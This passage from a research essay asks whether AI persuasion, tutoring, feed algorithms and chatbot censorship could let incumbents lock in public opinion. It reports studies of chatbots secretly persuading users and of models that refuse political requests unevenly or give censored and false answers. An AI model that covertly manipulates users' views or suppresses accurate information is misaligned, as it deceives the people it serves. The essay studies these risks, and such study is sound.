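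Elsayed and colleagues found that by the late 2010s, the effects were detectable only among men. Men with more East German schooling were less satisfied with the market economy and less likely to call the old regime a dictatorship. They were also more likely to support Alternative for Germany, a radical-right party with no roots in the communist regime. Women's views had been similar to men's in 1990, so later experience must have changed them. Women may have adapted faster to the new system. Younger East German women increasingly did better than men at school after reunification, but this evidence is only suggestive. The beliefs were therefore reversible for some people, and where they lasted, they could benefit a party that the communists would have despised.

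Other evidence suggests that schools can produce loyalty too. Taiwan's schools dropped most of their ideological content after martial law ended in 1987. *Good bye Chiang Kai-shek?* (2020) uses the cut-off birth dates for starting school to compare people who had more or less of the old education. People with more of it were more likely to support the Kuomintang, the party that had ruled under martial law, according to Tetteh and Edgell's *Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies* (2024). Tetteh and Edgell also cite research showing that communist parties were more likely to keep power after the transition in countries where communists had first introduced mass schooling. This loyalty helps a party but doesn't guarantee that it wins elections. The Kuomintang lost Taiwan's presidency in 2000, won it back in 2008 and lost it again in 2016.

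Tetteh and Edgell's study covers 97 countries under autocratic rule between 1950 and 2019. They used experts' ratings of how far each government controlled teachers and put its ideology into lessons. Autocracies that did more of this had fewer and smaller protests for democracy, and more demonstrations in favour of autocracy. Pupils may have believed what they learned, or people who didn't believe it may have assumed that others did and so expected few to join a protest. Obvious propaganda may also frighten people by showing how much the state controls. The study can't separate these explanations. A state strong enough to control every classroom is probably also good at stopping protests, which could partly explain why there were fewer protests for democracy.

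Schooling may also help rulers by making people passive, because graduates who don't support the government are little threat to it if they never take action such as signing a petition. *Does education indoctrinate?* (2020) uses surveys from many countries and estimates that higher education increases people's willingness to take civic action by 27% to 65% more in democracies than in autocracies.

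Values and loyalty can also become hard to separate if a government teaches that only one institution has the right to rule. The new Chinese textbooks said that political participation is orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party. Someone who accepts this can't easily support a rival party, however badly the current leaders perform, although they could still welcome new leaders from within the Party. Cantoni and colleagues did not ask students what they thought of the Party itself because the subject was too sensitive, so we don't know how many accepted the textbooks' claim.

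Lasting values can make it harder for a society to correct its mistakes, even when people feel no loyalty to a ruler. If a generation learns to despise a minority, voters may replace one government after another without ever correcting that mistake.

### AI tutors and companions

AI tutors and companions might influence children the way schools have, though this is conjecture. They could share several features of schooling that advertisements lack. A tutor could start when a child is six, teach them every day for a decade and decide whether they pass. The chatbot that secretly argued about basic income had none of these features.

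A government that already runs the schools would gain less from AI tutors than it might seem, but human teachers can skip a chapter or let the class know they don't believe it, and an AI tutor might never do either. It could also adapt each lesson to what a child's family already believed, which might avoid some of the backlash that German Americans showed. An AI companion at home could go further by competing with parents, whose influence has sometimes protected children from official teaching.

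The comparison is also open to doubt. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that antisemitism became more attractive to young people when many others around them shared it, and a child who learns alone with a machine may feel less of that social pressure. Parents who can choose among tutors may pick one that agrees with them, which would protect family beliefs from the state. Teenagers may also come to see the companion they had at seven, and the opinions it expressed, as babyish.

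Schooling is also slow. Suppose a government began giving every six-year-old a loyal AI tutor today. If adults lived to 80 and every year's group was the same size, the pupils would take about 43 years to become half of all adults. The army would change much sooner, because the first pupils could enlist in 12 years. Until then, the government would have to rely on people who had grown up without the tutors.

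## Could cheap persuasion make opinion too costly for a rival to reverse?

Loyal AI tutors would need decades to produce a loyal majority. An incumbent who wanted faster results could try to persuade adults instead, and build a majority so large that no rival could afford to break it up. In Kunievsky's model of elites who pay to shape opinion, an incumbent is protected mainly by persuasion being expensive for everybody else. AI seems to make a large majority easier to build by making persuasion cheap, but in the model, cheap persuasion makes majorities less safe if rivals can use it too.

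### A ruler with no rival

The model begins with a single elite that needs majority support for a policy, such as tariffs. The country has tariffs if the share of the public that supports them, *p*, is above one half, and doesn't if *p* is below one half. At exactly one half, the elite can choose. Whether the elite wants tariffs can change from one period to the next as circumstances change. It earns a payoff *H* when the policy matches its wishes and nothing when it doesn't. It can move a share *x* of the public to the other side at a cost *c*(*x*), which rises faster than *x*.

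Suppose *H* is 1 and *c*(*x*) is 25*x*². If 80% of people support tariffs and the elite now wants to abolish them, it has to persuade 30% of the public. That costs 2.25, more than twice what the change is worth. If only 55% support tariffs, the same change costs about 0.06. An elite that expects to change its mind therefore prefers a public close to an even split, where it can change the majority by persuading few people. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion further from an even split, and that opinion stays at an even split once it gets there. Cheaper persuasion only makes the elite move opinion there faster.

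This elite wants to steer opinion, and fixing opinion would make that harder. A government that has convinced 90% of its citizens that a neighbouring country is a mortal enemy will struggle to persuade them to accept a peace treaty.

The elite wants a divided public only because it doesn't know what it will want later. Rulers almost always know that they want to stay in power. If *p* measures support for the ruler instead of support for tariffs, the ruler has no reason to keep the public divided. Without a rival, the ruler also has no reason to pay for more than a bare majority.

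### Adding a rival

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy, and has the two take turns in government. Only the elite in government can move opinion. With one turn each, we can find out which majorities are safe by starting from the rival's turn:

1. The rival takes office and finds that a majority of ½ + *m* supports a policy it dislikes.
2. The cheapest way to change the policy is to bring opinion back to an even split, at a cost of *c*(*m*). Moving it further would cost more and gain nothing.
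3. The rival does this if *c*(*m*) is less than *H*. Otherwise it leaves opinion alone.
4. The majority is therefore safe once *m* reaches Δ, the margin at which *c*(Δ) = *H*.

Kunievsky calls ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ "semi-lock" positions. At ½ − Δ, the majority against the policy is safe. If the cost is *kx*² and *H* is 1, then Δ is the square root of 1/*k*, where *k* measures how expensive persuasion is, so Δ grows as persuasion gets cheaper.

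| *k* | Cost of moving 10% of the public | Δ | Smallest safe majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 10 points | 60% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 20 points | 70% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 32 points | 82% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 50 points | 100% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 71 points | None |

Cheap persuasion removes lock-in if both sides can use it. When persuasion is expensive, a 70% majority is enough to deter a rival. As it gets cheaper, deterring a rival takes a larger majority, and at *k* = 4 only a unanimous public is enough. Below *k* = 4, a rival could turn even a unanimous public for less than the policy is worth.

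The first elite also has to decide whether a safe majority is worth the cost. Suppose *k* is 25 and the elite inherits a 60% majority for a policy it likes. It values the next turn at 90% of the present one, and there is an 80% chance that it will still like the policy then. Raising the majority to 70% costs 0.25 and protects a future benefit worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the elite should do it. Reaching 70% from an even split would cost 1, which is more than the benefit it protects. With these numbers, locking in opinion is worthwhile only if the elite inherits a majority of at least about 53%.

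Even then the elite is taking a risk, because there is a 20% chance that it will change its mind by the next turn. If it does, the rival will be happy with the policy, and the elite will be stuck with public support that it paid for and no longer wants.

Over many turns, a majority can be worth more than one period's payoff. If winning it back were worth four times as much to the rival, the safe majority at *k* = 25 would rise from 70% to 90%. Kunievsky couldn't solve the longer game exactly and simulated it over 600 periods. Large majorities stayed where they were when persuasion was expensive, and opinion converged on an even split when it was cheap. At costs in between, either could happen, depending on how much the elites cared about the future and how well they could predict what they would want later.

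### When persuasion costs the rival more

Kunievsky gives both elites the same costs, but the calculation extends easily to unequal costs. Let the incumbent's cost be *k*ᵢ*x*² and the rival's *k*ᵣ*x*². Whether a majority is safe depends only on what the rival would have to pay to reverse it, so Δ is now the square root of *H*/*k*ᵣ. The incumbent's own cost determines whether it can afford to build a safe majority. Starting from an even split, the smallest one costs *k*ᵢΔ², which is *H* × *k*ᵢ/*k*ᵣ.

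If both sides have a *k* of 25, a safe majority of 70% costs the incumbent 1, the whole value of the prize. If AI reduces the incumbent's *k* to 2.5 and leaves the rival's at 25, the same majority costs only 0.1. But if AI reduces both to 2.5, no majority is safe, however cheaply the incumbent can build it. An incumbent that wants lock-in therefore has more reason to limit its rivals' persuasion, for instance by controlling the channels they use to reach people, than to improve its own.

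Persuading people could cost rivals more even if they had the same AI, because the company that built it could block it from producing arguments for them. The company would then have more power over the result than either side.

Differences in the ability to get people to listen probably create more inequality than differences in the quality of the AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading people who are free to ignore a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents to run the AI. Their survey experiments suggested that a hundred conversations would leave about five extra supporters a month later, so each lasting supporter would cost $74. Paying people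 to talk to the chatbot reduced this to between $48 and $53.

About $1 of the $74 went to the AI, and the rest went to getting people's attention. A government whose chatbot was on every school and office computer would already have that attention, so it would pay only for the AI, or about $1 per supporter. A rival who had to advertise would pay 74 times as much for the same conversation with the same model. If that ratio held at every scale, building a safe majority from an even split would cost the government little more than 1% of what the majority was worth.

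This estimate is generous to the government, since people who have to sit through a conversation may be harder to persuade than people who chose it. The $74 may also be too low, because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would work as well on people who clicked an advertisement as on paid survey participants, who took the conversations more seriously.

Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per supporter, but they assumed that advertisements are only 1% as effective in real life as in a survey. The median guess of the 12 experts they consulted was 14%, which would reduce the cost to about $7. A rival without access to the best AI might therefore be at less of a disadvantage than it seems, as long as it could still buy advertising.

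### Majorities that move by themselves

Taken literally, these costs suggest that today's majorities should be very safe. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing 130 million American adults their paid invitation would win about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of those who saw it. The cost of persuasion evidently rises steeply once a campaign has reached the people willing to talk to a political chatbot. A rival with no other method couldn't overturn even a 51% majority.

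Kunievsky's model assumes that opinion stays wherever the last elite left it. This assumption matters most for lock-in, but it is also the least realistic. Inflation or a scandal can shift opinion without anyone paying to shift it, and governments often lose their majorities this way.

Political scientists have long reported that ruling parties lose two to three percentage points of the vote per term. But in *A cruise-and-crash model of the cost of ruling*, which covers national and regional elections in Australia, Canada, Germany and the United States, Cuzán and Heggen (2025) found that a ruling party tends to win about the same share of the vote each time until the election that removes it, when it suffers nearly all of its losses. On average, the loss is no larger after a long time in office than after a short one.

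If this is typical, an incumbent has to be ready for a sudden collapse in support. We can model this as a possible drop of *z* just before the rival's turn, which raises the safe majority to ½ + Δ + *z*. Fidesz lost about 16 points between Hungary's elections of 2022 and 2026. A shock of that size raises the safe majority from 70% to 86% at *k* = 25, and from 82% to 98% at *k* = 10. No majority is safe once *k* falls below about 8.7, compared with 4 without the shock. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because part of Fidesz's loss came from Péter Magyar's campaigning, which the model already counts as persuasion by a rival.

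Opinion can also drift against an incumbent without any crisis. On issues that divide the parties, the public often moves away from whatever the government is doing. For example, support for more spending often falls after a government has spent more. An incumbent may therefore have to keep persuading people just to maintain its current level of support.

Another problem with Kunievsky's model is that turns in government are fixed. Public opinion decides which policy the country has but never who governs, so the rival is certain to get its turn, and with it the power to shape opinion. A real incumbent who keeps a majority may also keep office, in which case the rival has to persuade people from opposition, usually with less money and airtime. That raises the rival's costs and makes lock-in more likely than in the model. But a rival who might otherwise be out of power for decades has far more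 to gain from a single victory, and its donors may be willing to spend more to win it.

Finally, the model covers only one policy issue. A government might have 80% of the public behind it on pensions and 55% on a war. At *k* = 25, a rival couldn't afford to turn the public against the government's pension policy but could turn it against the war at a cost of about 0.06. A rival who can choose which issue to campaign on has a large advantage, which grows with the number of issues. That advantage disappears only if people support the government whatever it does. Schools have taught lasting values, but these rarely amounted to that kind of loyalty.

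### Renewing support every month

In Kunievsky's model, elites spend once to move opinion and it stays where they moved it, but the experiments on persuasion suggest that an incumbent would have to keep spending. How much support this could maintain depends on how far each round of persuasion moves people, how much of the effect remains when the next round comes, and whether the effects add up.

Suppose everyone has one persuasive conversation a month. Each conversation adds *d* points of support, and a share *r* of the total gain lasts until the next one. If *d* is 10 and *r* is 0.4, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, the gain rises from 10 points after the first conversation to 14, 15.6 and 16.2 after the next three, and levels off at *d*/(1 − *r*), or about 16.7.

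If the conversations stop, 40% of the support remains after one month, 16% after two and 6% after three. The table compares this with two less favourable cases, one where each conversation only restores the original effect and another where the effects accumulate but each conversation adds a single point.

| Monthly conversation | Right after it | Just before the next | Three months after the last |
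|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, effects add up | 16.7 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 points, effect only restored | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 point, effects add up | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the public would otherwise be evenly split, the first version gives the incumbent 57% to 67%, which is enough to win almost any election but short of the 70% that would deter a rival at *k* = 25. The second gives 54% to 60%, enough to win most elections but not to survive a collapse like the one in Hungary. In the third, persuasion matters only when the vote is very close.

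The one-point version uses the effect of hidden persuasion on an imaginary vote in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. That effect took two months, so treating it as a monthly gain is generous. But their results are also compatible with an effect of up to 3.7 points, which would level off at about six if repeated monthly. Ten points may be too low for an incumbent who can persuade people openly. If the 21-point effect of the experiment's single open conversation could be repeated every month, support would peak at 35 points above an even split, or 85%. Three months after the last conversation, only about two of those 35 points would remain.

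The value of 0.4 for *r* is based on points of agreement rather than shares of the public. Chen and colleagues measured both. In their first experiment, persuasion increased the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about five of those points, or 38%, remained after five weeks. On a broader scale of agreement, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206, so 57% of it remained. At 57% retention, a monthly gain of ten points would level off at about 23.

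### Do the effects add up?

Nobody knows whether the effects of monthly conversations would accumulate. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky found that a second round of partisan editorials made people's views still more extreme, but by less than the first round had. Repeating the climate messages had no such additional effect at first.

Velez and colleagues found no sign that hidden persuasion grew stronger over eight weeks, but their study is a weak test of monthly political conversations. The average participant had only three conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot argued for it, and fewer than two if it argued against it. An incumbent who could get everyone to talk about politics with a chatbot for ten minutes a month would give them much more to remember.

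More worryingly, a small part of each effect may fade very slowly, which a constant *r* doesn't capture. The 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests this, because they could still measure 14% of AI's effect.

Suppose that 14% of every ten-point gain lasts for at least a year and the rest fades quickly, so that 40% of the total remains after one month. Each conversation then adds 1.4 points of lasting support. If these add up, a year of monthly conversations would produce almost 17 lasting points. Support would peak at about 29 points, and three months after the last conversation it would still be at 17 instead of 1, so an incumbent could stop for that long and keep more than half of its peak support.

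This calculation depends on two uncertain assumptions. The share that remained could plausibly have been as low as 3%, which would leave less than four points of lasting support after a year. And the tenth conversation may have no lasting effect if the first has already convinced everyone who was going to be convinced. A study that gave people one conversation a month for a year and surveyed them six months later would be more informative about opinion lock-in than another measurement of a single conversation's effect.

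All these figures assume everyone takes part. If only a fifth of the public talked to the incumbent's chatbot each month, a ten-point effect on those people would move the whole public by two points, and support would level off at about three. More forceful persuasion may reduce participation. Velez and colleagues started with conversations in which their chatbot had used hidden persuasion, and generated new replies to the opening messages under instructions to persuade openly. A model that predicts which replies people like gave the new ones clearly lower scores.

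A government that can reach people for free is limited less by money than by how many people will take part. At five cents each, monthly conversations with 100 million adults would cost $60 million a year. A rival that had to buy attention at $3.68 per conversation would need about $4.4 billion a year for the same programme, and would run out of willing listeners long before spending that much.

### Steering opinion without fixing it

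An incumbent may be able to stay in power even if its rival could reverse any majority. Suppose the rival's *k* is 3, so it could move a unanimous public to an even split at a cost of 0.75. If the incumbent's *k* is only 0.1, it could restore unanimity at a cost of 0.025. In Kunievsky's model, this wouldn't help until the incumbent's next turn in government. Outside the model, an incumbent with a chatbot in every home might respond within days.

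A rival who expected the incumbent to win people back quickly would have less reason to try. If the rival could hold its majority for only a tenth of the period, the prize would shrink from 1 to 0.1. The rival wouldn't spend more than that, so a majority of about 68% would become safe even though the rival's persuasion was cheap. A fast response can therefore protect an incumbent much as high costs for the rival would.

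People in such a country might change their minds several times a year, and the incumbent could lead them from one policy to its opposite without losing their support. This gives the incumbent more freedom than a public with firm beliefs would. But it also makes the incumbent's hold on power more fragile, because it depends on keeping the system running and keeping people using it. If the lasting part of each persuasive effect doesn't accumulate, a three-month breakdown would undo nearly all of the system's work.

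Elections make steering riskier, because a rival who wins a majority on a single day can gain office for years, and the incumbent can't undo that by persuading people the following week. A ruler who can call an election at short notice can choose a more favorable day. In the first version of the monthly calculation, the incumbent has 67% right after a conversation and 57% just before the next one.

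## Can control of information sources stop people from changing their minds?

An incumbent who must keep winning people back can lose them to a rival's next good argument. One who controls what people read and whom they ask avoids much of that risk, because most people never hear the argument. Experiments in the United States and China suggest that this can work, largely because few people go looking for what they are missing. But Chinese students who did read news that the government censors changed many of their opinions, so the opinions that censorship protects may be fragile.

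Suppose electricity bills double because the managers of a state company made bad decisions. If the government defended the company, it might lose the argument. It could instead make news feeds show fewer posts about bills, and have an AI assistant answer questions about them by explaining world gas prices. Everything the assistant said could be true, and most people would never think to ask about the company. A rival would have to spend more to tell them about the managers' decisions, and raising a rival's persuasion costs protects a majority better than lowering the incumbent's own.

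### What a feed can change

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the other, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 Americans on X to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithm and the rest had not, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and of switching it off.

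| Feed before, then during the experiment | Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | Held negative views of Ukraine's president | Followed a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then algorithm | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithm, then algorithm | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithm, then chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

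People who switched on X's algorithmic feed moved to the right on these questions, while people who switched it off barely moved. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. On a combined measure of policy and current events, switching the feed on moved people by 0.12 standard deviations. The open conversation about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested had three times that effect, while their eight weeks of hidden persuasion had less than a third of it. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but differences in exposure probably explain much of the gap between the feed and the hidden persuasion. About half of the posts in the feed were political, whereas the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to mention basic income.

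The algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched it on. If they had switched it off again, they would still have seen posts from those activists, which would have renewed the effect. An incumbent who controlled a feed might therefore need to bias it for only a few weeks, and could then point out that everyone was free to use a neutral one.

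This is still an inference, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues compared two groups that started out with different feeds. Differences in age, education and similar traits don't explain why only one group's opinions changed. But people who choose a chronological feed may care more about deciding for themselves, which could affect how they react to an algorithm.

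Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effect. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Nor did attitudes change when researchers reduced the amount of content from like-minded people or the number of reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

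All of these Meta experiments took something away from people who were already used to the platforms, so they could have missed an effect that had already happened. Alternatively, X and Meta may have had different algorithms. Experiments in which people quit Facebook give some support to the first explanation, because quitting also removes the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation. Another, from 2020, seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

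The most important result from X for opinion lock-in may be that party loyalty didn't change. The algorithm mainly affected Republicans and independents, so it seems to have strengthened views people already leaned towards. The algorithm also helped the opposition, since the president in 2023 was a Democrat. A feed helps an incumbent only if its owner is willing or the government can control the owner, as Viktor Orbán's allies controlled much of Hungary's media.

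### Low demand for forbidden news

China's government blocks many foreign websites. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, and gave some of them free tools to get round the blocks for 18 months. Nearly half of the students who received only the tools never used them, and almost none of those who did spent any time on blocked foreign news sites. Price can't have been much of an obstacle before the experiment, since such tools normally cost between nothing and $25 a month.

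For four months, the researchers also gave some students small incentives to visit Western news sites. These students kept reading foreign news after the incentives stopped, and came to trust it more. About 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended, so fear of the government is unlikely to have kept them away at first. They had apparently underestimated how useful the news would be.

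Reading it changed their views on many subjects. They became more sceptical of the government, more likely to want changes to China's institutions and more pessimistic about economic growth. In Chen and Yang's ranking of all the students from least to most affected by such information, the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. These students were no more likely to plan to protest, but they were more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad, which could even help a ruler by removing critics.

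The news spread only a little between roommates. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used these results to simulate the effects on a larger scale. Giving many more students free access alone would leave most students uninformed, but if every student also received the incentives, the news would eventually reach all students.

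These students' opinions were not locked in, since outside news could still change them. But a rival would have had to get them to read it, and making a website accessible would not have been enough. An incumbent can therefore benefit from censorship that only makes outside news inconvenient to reach. China's government sometimes shuts off the cheaper tools for getting around censorship during the annual meeting of the People's Congress, but mostly leaves them alone, presumably because businesses need them.

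Blocking something that people already enjoy is riskier. Chen and Yang cite research which found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users found ways round the block and then visited other forbidden sites for the first time.

### Asking an AI instead

AI could weaken this kind of control. A student who never reads foreign newspapers might ask a chatbot about the economy while writing an essay, and a frank answer could have the same effect as the incentives in Beijing. A government can prevent this if it controls how chatbots answer.

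Since August 2023, China has required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and banned them from producing content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and officials check how they answer politically sensitive questions.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the questions, while the others refused less than 3%. The model that refused 10% was released before the rules took effect. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so general caution doesn't explain it well, but the study can't prove that the rules caused it.

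Unlike a refusal, a false or incomplete answer doesn't let the user know that the subject is sensitive. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used different questions and found that DeepSeek refused few of them outright, but gave many answers that left out critical material or replaced it with the government's framing.

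The restrictions on Chinese models seem to target organisation more than criticism. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country involved. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China. They also refused more often when a request involved mobilising people, even peacefully and in support of the government. This would suit a ruler whose public is hiding its real views, because people who can't organise have trouble finding out how many others agree with them.

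The United States has more limited rules. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) mentions a 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government and a plan to make companies measure political bias in the AI they sell to the government. Both concern what the government buys, but a company might also adjust its public models to avoid maintaining two versions.

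Governments can also influence models they don't regulate, through the text the models learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of an open training dataset for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of all documents, but in up to 24% of those mentioning particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which means much of the text had spread elsewhere.

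To test the effect of such text, the researchers trained one of Meta's smaller models on an additional 6,400 state-scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Human judges also compared answers about China from the commercial model GPT-3.5, and found the Chinese answers more favourable than the English ones 75% of the time.

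The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, commercial models tended to describe the governments of countries with little press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to seek it. They did not measure whether readers believed what the models wrote.

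American models sometimes also apply foreign governments' restrictions to people who don't live under them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, used an internet connection in Australia to ask ten models for material criticising political leaders (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, 2026). The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such criticism and 14% of requests about freer countries. Refusals varied widely by model. In Osmonbekov's *Multi-part case study on China's media* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing.

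### When users and models learn from each other

False beliefs could also become locked in without anyone planning it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which people learn from an AI system that has itself learned from people. Their mathematical model works as follows:

1. A group of *N* − 1 users and one AI system try to estimate something, such as the inflation rate. Each user keeps making observations, which are imprecise but right on average.
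2. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and tells everyone the result.
3. Each user combines this answer, with a weight of λ₂, with their own observations. They treat the answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views.
4. The AI learns from the users' new beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, the users eventually settle on the truth. If it is greater than 1, they become confident in something false. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is about 4. Each time old evidence passes through the AI, its weight is then multiplied by about four, so after five passes it counts about a thousand times as much as a new observation. If the first observations were too low, everyone becomes sure of a figure that is too low, even though they can still check prices themselves.

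This result depends on users never realising that the AI is repeating their own views back to them, and on the AI having no other source of facts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities that AI systems don't learn from people could break the loop. They also note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows. Nobody in the model chooses the false belief, so that belief could hurt an incumbent as easily as help one. An incumbent who controlled the AI might be able to bias its early answers and let the loop reinforce that bias, but the model doesn't include such an actor.

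Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about controversial topics. Opinions converged on extreme positions, but the same small language model played both the people and the authority, so this is weak evidence about humans.

The evidence from real users is mixed. One study examined a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's models for ideas about morality, politics or religion. The range of these ideas narrowed over time among people who used GPT-4 and widened among those who used GPT-3.5. It also tended to narrow when a new version of a model arrived. In an analysis that followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. People can also write to a chatbot about a narrower range of ideas without coming to agree with one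 another.

### What gets past the controls

People can see for themselves that food costs more, that their wages have fallen or that a neighbour's son has died in a war. These observations are much more precise than the ones in Qiu and colleagues' model, and millions of people can make them at once. But they cover only part of what people need to know to judge a government. A family knows about its own loss, but not whether the army has lost 5,000 soldiers or 50,000. The students in Beijing lived in China's economy every day, yet foreign news still made them more pessimistic about it, so censors could evidently do much to influence their expectations.

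Foreign AI systems could provide some of the information that a government censors. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, but people can download open models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. A government can't easily censor a model that runs on somebody's own computer.

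However, an open model may bring censorship with it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and carried over to other models trained on its output. Liu and colleagues found that the models refusing most often were not the hardest to trick into answering, but a user has to want the answer enough to try. If few students would open a foreign newspaper when given free access, few people are likely to install a foreign model for its political views. They might install it because it writes better code, then come across its political views by accident. But ordinary users seldom discuss politics with chatbots, which limits both hidden persuasion and accidental exposure to a rival's views.

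An AI system can also lose some of its influence if people suspect it of manipulation. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that its training data was skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version, which included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the conversation's persuasive effect by 28%, leaving most of it intact. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who had read this warning argued back more and trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards.

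People may need such a warning to become suspicious. Velez and colleagues detected no fall in trust among users of their secretly persuasive chatbot, even though those users perceived slightly more bias. Users also can't easily compare experiences, because only the person who made a request sees the refusal. Deleted posts, by contrast, can be found and counted by outsiders, as Liu and colleagues point out.

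The same suspicion can protect an incumbent. The warnings about ChatGPT worked without proof that its answers were biased. If a government told its supporters that foreign models are enemy propaganda, they might discount accurate answers about the government's failures. The government would also have to make its own AI seem more trustworthy, which could be difficult if people came to distrust chatbots in general.

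## Would opinion matter more than force once force can be automated?

Controlling what people believe takes a lot of work, and a ruler needs to do it only if unbelievers are dangerous. So far they always have been, because every ruler has depended on people who could refuse to obey. If machines could do the policing and fighting, force would probably matter more than opinion for keeping power over generations. But opinion would still matter a great deal before then, because it helps determine who controls the machines.

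### Hume's argument

In 1741 the philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked why a few people can govern so many so easily. He answered that "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion", and thought this was as true of military despotisms as of free countries. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The governed greatly outnumber their rulers and would win any contest of strength if they acted together.
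2. A ruler's own strength reaches only as far as his arms. The rest of his force comes from people who act for him.
3. Those people obey because of what they believe, for instance that he has a right to rule, that they benefit from his rule, or that everybody else will obey him.
4. Every ruler therefore depends on the opinions of at least some of the people he governs.

A Roman emperor could drive his ordinary subjects like cattle, but he had to persuade the soldiers of his own guard.

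In this argument, opinion includes more than support for the ruler. A soldier who hates the emperor but expects his comrades to obey will probably obey too, and Hume counts that expectation as an opinion. So by Hume's argument, an unpopular ruler can stay in power as long as enough armed people keep thinking it wise to obey. This fits the history of regimes that lasted after most people had stopped believing in them.

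Automated coercion removes the second premise, because the ruler's force no longer has to come from other people. This could happen long before machines replace every soldier. Suppose a ruler has an army of 100,000 and needs 60,000 of them, or 60%, to put down an uprising. If machines that always obey do the work of 40,000 soldiers, the ruler needs only 20,000 of the remaining 60,000, or a third. If machines do the work of 60,000, the ruler doesn't need any soldiers, provided that those who refuse to obey don't join the uprising.

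Somebody would still have to build, repair and supply the machines and train the AI systems that run them. For a while, a ruler might depend on engineers at an AI company as Roman emperors depended on their guard. A ruler would escape Hume's argument completely only if AI did that work too, and did it as the ruler wanted.

### The case for force

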